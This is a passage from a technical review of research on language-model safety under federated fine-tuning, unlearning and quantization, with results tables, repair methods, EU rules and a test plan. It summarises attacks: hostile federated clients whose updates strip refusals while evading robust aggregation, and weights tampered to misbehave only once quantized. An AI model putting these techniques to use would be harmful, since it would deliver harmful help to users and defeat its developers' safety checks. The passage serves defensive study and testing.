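| Averaging, no hostile clients | 66.2% | 43.3% | 4.19 | 4.75 |
| Averaging | 26.0% | 12.3% | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Median | 23.9% | 10.6% | 3.88 | 4.74 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4% | 14.0% | 4.20 | 4.43 |
| Krum | 27.9% | 9.4% | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| Repair with existing data | 44.2% | 17.5% | 4.11 | 4.85 |
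| Repair with another model's text | 84.2% | 82.1% | 4.23 | 4.33 |
| Repair with the model's own text | 72.9% | 57.7% | 3.73 | 4.39 |

The hostile clients barely changed helpfulness, so a server-side test of helpfulness alone would have revealed little. None of the three robust rules made much difference. But this was not a fair test of their guarantees, because three updates per round are too few for Krum to tolerate any hostile client, and hostile clients must have been the majority in roughly 18 of the 100 rounds.

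Ye and colleagues give another reason for the failure. Honest clients train the model to answer ordinary requests in detail, and hostile clients train it to answer harmful requests in detail, so their updates look alike. When the researchers compared the directions of the updates, those from hostile clients did not form a separate group.

These experiments used the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training. The model had to learn refusals from the honest clients' conversations, so the experiments show how hostile clients interfere with that learning, not how a safety-trained model loses refusals.

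In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) tested four safety-trained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Initially, all four answered fewer than 4% of harmful requests. With hostile clients in the federation, LoRA training raised that share above 70% within 20 rounds in most cases. Two methods that train far fewer parameters typically raised it to between 40% and 60%, but they were also less reliable at teaching the models the new task.

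### When honest clients have different data

In Li and colleagues' experiments, all clients took part in every round, which gives robust aggregation a better chance. They fine-tuned the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini with 12 honest and 3 hostile clients. The honest clients had medical questions, mathematics problems or, in the last case, six clients with each. Besides the median, the researchers tried three more elaborate rules. The geometric median finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. DnC looks for the direction in which updates differ most and discards those furthest along it. ClippedClustering limits the size of updates, groups them by direction and keeps the largest group. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that the model answered harmfully, which was 1.3% before fine-tuning:

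| Aggregation | Medical only | Mathematics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

ClippedClustering stopped the attack when all honest clients had the same kind of data, but every method failed when their data differed. Honest clients with two kinds of data already produce two groups of updates, so a third group from the attackers no longer stands out.

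DnC may even have discarded honest clients and kept hostile ones. With mixed data, accuracy on medical questions was 52.0% with DnC, 59.5% with plain averaging and 56.9% before fine-tuning, while mathematics improved. Discarding many of the medical updates would explain this pattern. Each figure seems to come from one run, but the differences in harmful answers are far too large to be due to chance.

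### Learning to recognise bad updates

Tao and colleagues found that a server can distinguish hostile updates from honest ones if it has labelled examples to train on. This need not contradict Ye and colleagues. Suppose an update contains 100 numbers, each of which varies between honest clients with a standard deviation of 1, and hostile clients differ only by a shift of 4 in one number. The squared distance between two honest updates averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 28. The squared distance between an honest update and a hostile one averages 216, which is too close to 200 for Krum to tell them apart reliably. A classifier trained on labelled updates can put most of its weight on the number that shifts.

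Tao and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on updates from a simulated federation, then used it to reduce the weight of suspicious clients. In the most effective version, each client also trains a separate LoRA copy from a fixed starting point. The classifier checks this copy, which never enters the shared model. The table gives the share of safe responses from Llama 3.1 8B with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data:

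| Hostile clients | Plain averaging | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8% | – |
| 20% | 20.8% | 77.3% |
| 30% | 14.8% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 7.3% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 75.4% |

With 30% hostile clients, the best conventional defence reached only 20.6%. But the classifier was trained on different examples from the same harmful datasets that the hostile clients used. It also needs retraining for each language model, and all clients have to start LoRA training from the same random values. The separate copy creates another weakness, because the server relies on each client to train both copies on the same data.

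Bad updates may also change over time. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a federation on four subjects in turn, including privacy and digital security, with matching harmful examples. They compared Tao and colleagues' detectors with a new one that adapts to each subject while limiting changes to what it learned earlier. With the older detector that checks every training step, the average share of safe responses fell from 93.5% after the second subject to 53.1% after the third, then recovered to 93.7%. The share fell from 95.1% to 83.4% with the older version that uses separate copies, and from 96.6% to 87.6% with the new detector.

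After the fourth subject, the new detector outperformed the version with separate copies by only 0.6 points. To adapt, it also needs labelled examples of good and bad updates for each subject, which a real server may not have. Ma and colleagues did not test it against hostile clients that coordinate or change their behaviour to avoid detection.

### Repairing the shared model

A server can repair the combined model instead of trying to identify bad clients. This works with secure aggregation, because it needs no individual updates, and it doesn't exclude clients with unusual data. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the best repair used examples written by another language model and made the shared model safer than it would have been without hostile clients. Repair with the model's own text looked less successful when the researchers measured safety by counting refusal phrases instead of using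 the judge. By that count, safety was 62.7% with LMSYS-Chat and 51.5% with WildChat, compared with 82.9% and 79.0% without hostile clients.

Repair can reduce performance on the task the clients wanted to learn. Li and colleagues let hostile clients take part in the first rounds and then removed them. The models continued to answer harmful requests at about the same rate while the honest clients trained on medical questions. Clients with safety examples then brought the rate below 10% within a few rounds. But the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell by up to 3% on medical questions and by 20% on mathematics. Ye and colleagues saw smaller changes in general helpfulness, so the size of the loss probably depends on the repair data and the task. Including ordinary examples, as they did, may help preserve other abilities.

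A repair can also leave a backdoor in place if the safety examples don't contain the feature that triggers it. Neither study measured whether the repaired models became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, as the distilled reasoning models in *RealSafe-R1* did.

### Harmful examples on honest devices

Honest clients may have harmful text in their chat logs without knowing it. In *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, Noh and Baek (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across 20 clients, each with a dataset in which 30% of the answers were harmful. The share of safe responses on AdvBench fell from 99.6% to 72.5%. Helpfulness also fell, from 6.8 to 2.7 out of 10.

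A filter on each client's device removed about 74% of the harmful examples, but 43% of the examples it removed were acceptable. These rates imply that about 13% of the remaining data was harmful. Safety rose only to 81.2%, and helpfulness fell further to 2.4.

Constitutional AI on the server worked better. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles, then trains on the new versions. A short training session after each round raised safety to 96.2% and helpfulness to 5.8. Limiting the training to 50 steps cut it from about 80 minutes per round to 3.2 minutes.

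Replacing harmful answers with refusals can be more effective than deleting the harmful examples. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a classifier with 25 million parameters, small enough for a phone, to find harmful requests in the clients' data. About 40% of the data was harmful. The original model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, answered 10.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. After federated training without a filter, it answered 30.8%. Deleting the flagged examples reduced this to 25.6%, while replacing their answers with refusals reduced it to 14.0%.

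The model did not become overcautious. It refused 5.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 7.2% before training. But its score on a truthfulness test fell from 46.9% to 38.9%, so good refusal results did not mean it had kept its other safety-related behaviour.

### Whether harmless clients are enough to cause a loss

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals when one developer has all the data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused only about 60% to 66% of harmful requests after LoRA training on a general instruction set. Federated averaging has no obvious way to prevent this, because it combines updates that all train the model to answer.

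The federated evidence is mixed. In Li and colleagues' single-subject tests, ClippedClustering appears to have removed the hostile updates, so the model was trained on something close to harmless data. After twenty rounds, Phi-3.5-mini answered 0.0% of AdvBench's harmful requests when trained on medicine and 3.0% when trained on mathematics, compared with 1.3% originally. The training apparently did little harm to its refusals.

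After deleting flagged examples, Zhu and colleagues got 25.6%, compared with 10.8%. Harmless data may have caused this loss, which they attribute to the lack of examples that teach refusal. But their classifier may have missed some harmful examples, and even a few of those can remove many refusals.

The choice of harmless data also affects how many refusals a model learns in the first place. When Ye and colleagues replaced half of each honest client's LMSYS-Chat conversations with programming examples, the share of safe responses without any hostile clients was 42.1% instead of 66.2%. The base model had no refusals to lose, so the share was probably lower because the model saw fewer refusals in training. Even without an attack, server-side repair with the model's own text raised the share of safe responses from 43.3% to 69.6% when the clients' data was WildChat.

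## What happens when the methods are combined, and what has to be tested again

Developers often apply several of these methods to the same model. A group of ten hospitals might fine-tune a safety-trained chat model together, repair its refusals on the server and then quantize it to run on laptops. Each step changes the weights that the earlier steps produced, so it can undo what they achieved.

Rounding can erase any small update. A 4-bit quantizer with a step of 1/7 stores every weight between about 0.214 and 0.357 as 2/7. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget a private document, and this lowers one weight from 0.32 to 0.30. The full-precision model uses the new value, but the 4-bit copy uses 2/7 either way, so the training has no effect on this weight in that copy. With 8 bits and a step of 1/127, the two values become 41/127 and 38/127, which preserves most of the change.

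Federated averaging makes small updates more common. If one of ten hospitals raises a weight by 0.2 to suit its rare cases and the others leave it unchanged, the average rises by only 0.02, which 4-bit rounding can easily remove.

### Forgotten text that comes back

The best evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, for example because of a privacy request or a copyright claim. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized them. They used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the text less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the text as an answer to avoid. They tried each method alone and with two safeguards for other knowledge: further training on text the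 model should still know, and a penalty for changing its predictions on that text.

The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Books, full precision | Books, 8-bit | Books, 4-bit | News, full precision | News, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| Retrained without the text | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
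| Gradient ascent, further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 14.1 | 33.8 |
| NPO, further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| NPO, penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 16.6 | 34.1 |

When quantized to 8 bits, the models still seemed to have forgotten the text, but at 4 bits most of them reproduced much of it. GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results on the news articles as plain rounding. The model trained with gradient ascent and no safeguard had nothing left to recover, but it also scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

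Zhang and colleagues report that models with a safeguard kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The second figure seems to compare each 4-bit model with a 4-bit copy of the model before unlearning. In their example, the share rises from 13% to 89%, and the 4-bit score after unlearning, 75.6, is 89% of the 4-bit score before unlearning (85.3) but only 76% of the full-precision score (99.8). *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rise from 13% to 54% for the news articles. These figures match the news scores in the table divided by 58.4, the full-precision score before unlearning. Comparison with a 4-bit copy shows that quantization nearly cancels unlearning, while comparison with the full-precision model also reflects what quantization itself makes a model forget.

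### Why rounding undoes unlearning

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small weight updates. Developers use low learning rates and safeguards to protect the model's other knowledge, so the weights change little, and the models from before and after unlearning become nearly identical when quantized. As this explanation predicts, quantization also restored useful knowledge that unlearning had accidentally damaged. After NPO with the penalty, the score for news the model should have kept was 33.3 at full precision and 48.8 at 4 bits, close to the 48.2 that the quantized model scored before unlearning.

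In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured how much unlearning changes a model's weights. In the existing methods they tested, the typical change was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between neighbouring values in NF4, a common 4-bit format. If weights lie at random positions between the rounding boundaries, at most about 2% of them would be stored differently in NF4 after unlearning.

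A change smaller than a whole step can survive rounding, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues claim. With a step of 1/7, raising a weight from 0.35 to 0.37 moves its rounded value from 2/7 to 3/7. Across many weights, a change of 0.02 alters the stored value of about 14% of them, each by 0.143, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding therefore replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large, scattered ones.

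Small shifts in an unlearned model's weights would do the most harm if forgetting depends on a precise combination of weights, and Wang and colleagues found signs that it does. Near the unlearned model's weights, the loss on the text to be forgotten changed much more steeply than the loss on the text to be kept. As with pruning, a shift of the same size does more harm where the loss curves more sharply.

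Repairs to refusals may be vulnerable for the same reason. A server that restores refusals with short, gentle training also makes small changes to the model, so developers need to measure the repair's effect on the quantized model.

### When forgetting survives

Quantization doesn't always restore the knowledge that unlearning removed. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), 4-bit quantization raised a model's score for knowledge of the Harry Potter books from 2.1 to 30.3 after unlearning with NPO. But on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the accuracy of an NPO-trained model stayed at 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. NPO may have changed that model more drastically. In one example, it answered an open question about viruses with a meaningless repeated string.

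Sadhu and colleagues found a small recovery of hazardous biological knowledge, which they report as up to 5 percentage points in one part of the paper and 6 to 7 in another. Methods whose effects survived quantization had often achieved little before it, lowering accuracy by 1.6 points on average.

The order of the steps also matters. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of compression, unlearning and knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a finished model. When they combined one editing method with 25% pruning by Wanda, the edits scored 0.95 out of 1 in the better order and 0.71 in the worse one. The order made almost no difference to the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

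Kolbeinsson and colleagues generally recommend unlearning before compressing. This seems to conflict with the recovery of the Harry Potter text, but when they compressed first, they had to compress the model again after unlearning, so both orders ended with compression. They also tested unlearning of hazardous knowledge, which seems to return less readily than memorised text.

Several newer methods try to make forgetting survive quantization:

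- Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. For NPO with further training, this cut the 4-bit match with the books from 66.0 to 0.0, but lowered the score for related knowledge the model should keep from 53.2 to 43.2.
- Wang and colleagues simulated rounding in the most sensitive weights during unlearning. For gradient ascent with the penalty, the 4-bit score for knowledge of the unwanted news fell from 50.9 to 33.0, about the level of a model that never saw it. The score for other news fell from 45.8 to 38.9.
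- Sadhu and colleagues confined the updates to about 3% of the weights and enlarged any that were too small to survive rounding. Quantization then lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by 4 points instead of raising it. Their software estimates the necessary size only to within a factor of ten, so the guarantee they prove may not hold for every weight.
- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses LoRA for the unlearning, after confirming that ordinary methods suffer far more at 4 bits than at 8.

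Papers on two other unlearning methods also report good results after quantization. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of the unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit quantization reduced general ability somewhat. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the unlearned model's score for knowledge of the unwanted news from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a quantized model retrained without that news.

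According to Sadhu and colleagues, researchers still usually test unlearning at full precision, immediately after training. This has started to change. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) both include 4-bit quantization among their stress tests.

### Restoring refusals during quantization

Quantization can also repair damage from an earlier step. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) used it to restore refusals that a model lost in fine-tuning. Their method is based on the observation that a safety-trained model's activations differ clearly between harmful and harmless requests, and that fine-tuning blurs this difference.

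For each layer of the original model, they train a simple linear classifier to separate the two kinds of request. They then quantize the fine-tuned model, adjusting the scaling and the range of the rounded values to meet two goals. On harmless requests, each layer's output should stay close to that of the fine-tuned model. On harmful ones, the activations h should move further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, which means lowering

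log(1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w and b are the classifier's weights and offset. A harmful request with a score w · h + b of −1, on the wrong side of the boundary, adds 1.31 to the loss. At a score of 2 it adds only 0.13.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca instructions with the same process followed by Q-realign at 8 bits. The harmful share is the proportion of harmful examples mixed into the fine-tuning data:

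| Model | Harmful share | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, Q-realign | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 10% | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% | 51.0% | 11.0% | 47.9% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

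Tan and colleagues used 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples to train and test the classifiers, and 150 harmful and 50 harmless ones for the quantization. The method needs no example refusals, and repairing a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 40 minutes on a consumer GPU. A much simpler defence is to fine-tune without a safety prompt and add one when the model is in use. This also did fairly well, reducing Llama-2's harmful answers from 44.2% to 15.0%.

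Q-realign works less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 13.6% of requests and scored 45.4% on MMLU. With 4-bit activations as well, harmful answers fell to 2.9%, but the MMLU score fell to 28.4%, barely better than guessing. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this apparent gain in safety is meaningless.

The tests included no model larger than 9 billion parameters, and the reported results omit how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. That refusal rate is important because the method pushes activations towards a region associated with refusal, and the activations for harmless questions about poisons or weapons may already lie close to it.

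*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also builds safety into quantization, using the contrastive loss described earlier, which needs no harmful requests. With weights and activations at 4 bits, its version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5 for the best competing method and 62.6 for the original model. The competing method had slightly lower perplexity, so choosing between the two copies by perplexity would have meant taking the one with the lower safety score. But SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so these scores are weak evidence about refusals.

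### Checking a downloaded model

An attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. A user who quantizes a downloaded model therefore has to test the quantized copy, and test again if they switch to another format. Someone who downloads a ready-made 4-bit file has to test that file. Testing only whether the model refuses harmful requests isn't enough, because the hidden behaviour may also be inserting content into answers or refusing ordinary requests.

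Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, propose a repair for users who don't know whether a model has been tampered with. It feeds the same input to the full-precision and quantized versions of each layer and records how their outputs differ on harmless text. It then finds the main directions of these differences and corrects the quantized layer along them:

repaired output = quantized output + P · (full-precision output − quantized output)

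where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen directions. Suppose the full-precision output is (1.0, 0.4), the quantized output is (0.6, 0.3), and P keeps only the first component. The repaired output is then (1.0, 0.3). The correction can be stored as a small addition to each layer, so the full-precision model isn't needed once the repair is finished.

The table gives the share of attempts in which models that had been tampered with fulfilled harmful requests, averaged over three attacks. The small repair corrects 32 directions per layer, and the full repair corrects every direction found:

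| Model | Full precision | Quantized | Small repair | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6.2% | 84.4% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.6% | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9% | 87.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The small repair uses about 3.2% more memory and raised MMLU scores by 0.6 to 2.3 points over the unrepaired copies. An existing method for correcting quantization errors raised the scores by 2.0 to 3.0 points but left the rate of harmful answers at 31% to 49%. Restoring a model's general ability therefore doesn't guarantee that its safety behaviour is restored too.

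Adding random noise to the weights sometimes worked about as well as ReQOR, but only when the amount of noise was right. With a tenth as much noise, one attack on Gemma still succeeded 43% of the time, and a user who doesn't know the attack can't easily tune the noise. ReQOR uses the full-precision model as a trusted reference, so it can't help if that model already misbehaves or if the user has only the quantized file.

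### What the EU's rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning all the weights would reach that threshold at about 5 trillion tokens. A set of 15,000 instructions with 300 tokens each contains 4.5 million tokens, about a millionth of that. Post-training quantization also uses far too little computing power to reach the threshold.

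The computing power used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how much its safety changes, since fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals in some models in the experiments described earlier. A company below the threshold may still have duties under other parts of the Act, depending on how it uses the model.

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has a safety chapter for the most capable ones, which allows lighter assessment of a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. The developer has to consider benchmark scores and any known differences that could increase the risk. This is sensible for light compression, but multiple-choice scores can fail to show that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, so the comparison should include open-ended requests and attacks.

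A developer's safety report is much more useful to people who deploy the model if it states the precision and serving software used in the tests. Without those details, they can't tell whether the results apply to the copy they run.

### A test plan for a deployed model

For a chat model, a developer could use the following plan:

1. Record the exact weight file, quantization format, serving program and version, chat format, system prompt, temperature and KV cache precision. Run every test with these settings.
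2. Send 1,200 varied harmful requests to the original model twice and to the deployed model once. Count the refusals that became answers, and compare this number with how often the original disagreed with itself.
3. Send both models 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous, to check for excessive caution. Label incoherent responses separately in all tests.
4. Have people read every answer to a request that the original refused, plus a random sample of the other responses, to check the automatic judge.
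5. Compare accuracy and refusals for each relevant language, group of users and kind of task, with about 1,000 prompts for each important group.
6. Attack both models with the same number of attempts, and let the attacker adapt to each one separately.
7. If an earlier step removed knowledge or repaired refusals, repeat that step's own tests on the deployed model.

If the original model refuses about 1,000 of the 1,200 requests and the deployed model answers 10 of those, the flip rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the deployed model answers none of them, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%.

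Results for each group need similar numbers of prompts. If both models are right about 90% of the time, testing them on separate samples of 200 prompts gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for the difference between them, and samples of 1,000 give 2.6 points. Using the same prompts for both models usually narrows the margin. With many groups, some apparent losses will be due to chance, so the developer should retest those groups on new prompts.

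The number of attack attempts matters because repeated attempts can turn a small difference in success rate into a large one. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time against the original model and 2% of the time against the deployed model. If attempts are independent, making 50 per request would produce at least one success for 39% of requests to the original and 64% of requests to the deployed model. Testing with only one attempt per request would barely reveal the difference.

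Steps 2 and 3 require 4,200 responses, which most companies can afford. Volunteers with less computing time could start with 300 harmful requests and use the screen based on refusal wording to choose which copies to examine more closely. Developers should set acceptable limits before seeing the results, and might reject a copy for even one new answer that gives usable help with a very dangerous task.

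The developer should rerun at least the paired tests after any change to the weights, quantization format, serving program or system prompt. Keeping a copy of the model from each stage makes it easier to find which stage caused a loss of safety or robustness. If the fine-tuned model still refuses a request at 16 bits but answers it at 4 bits, the developer can change the quantization without repeating the fine-tuning.
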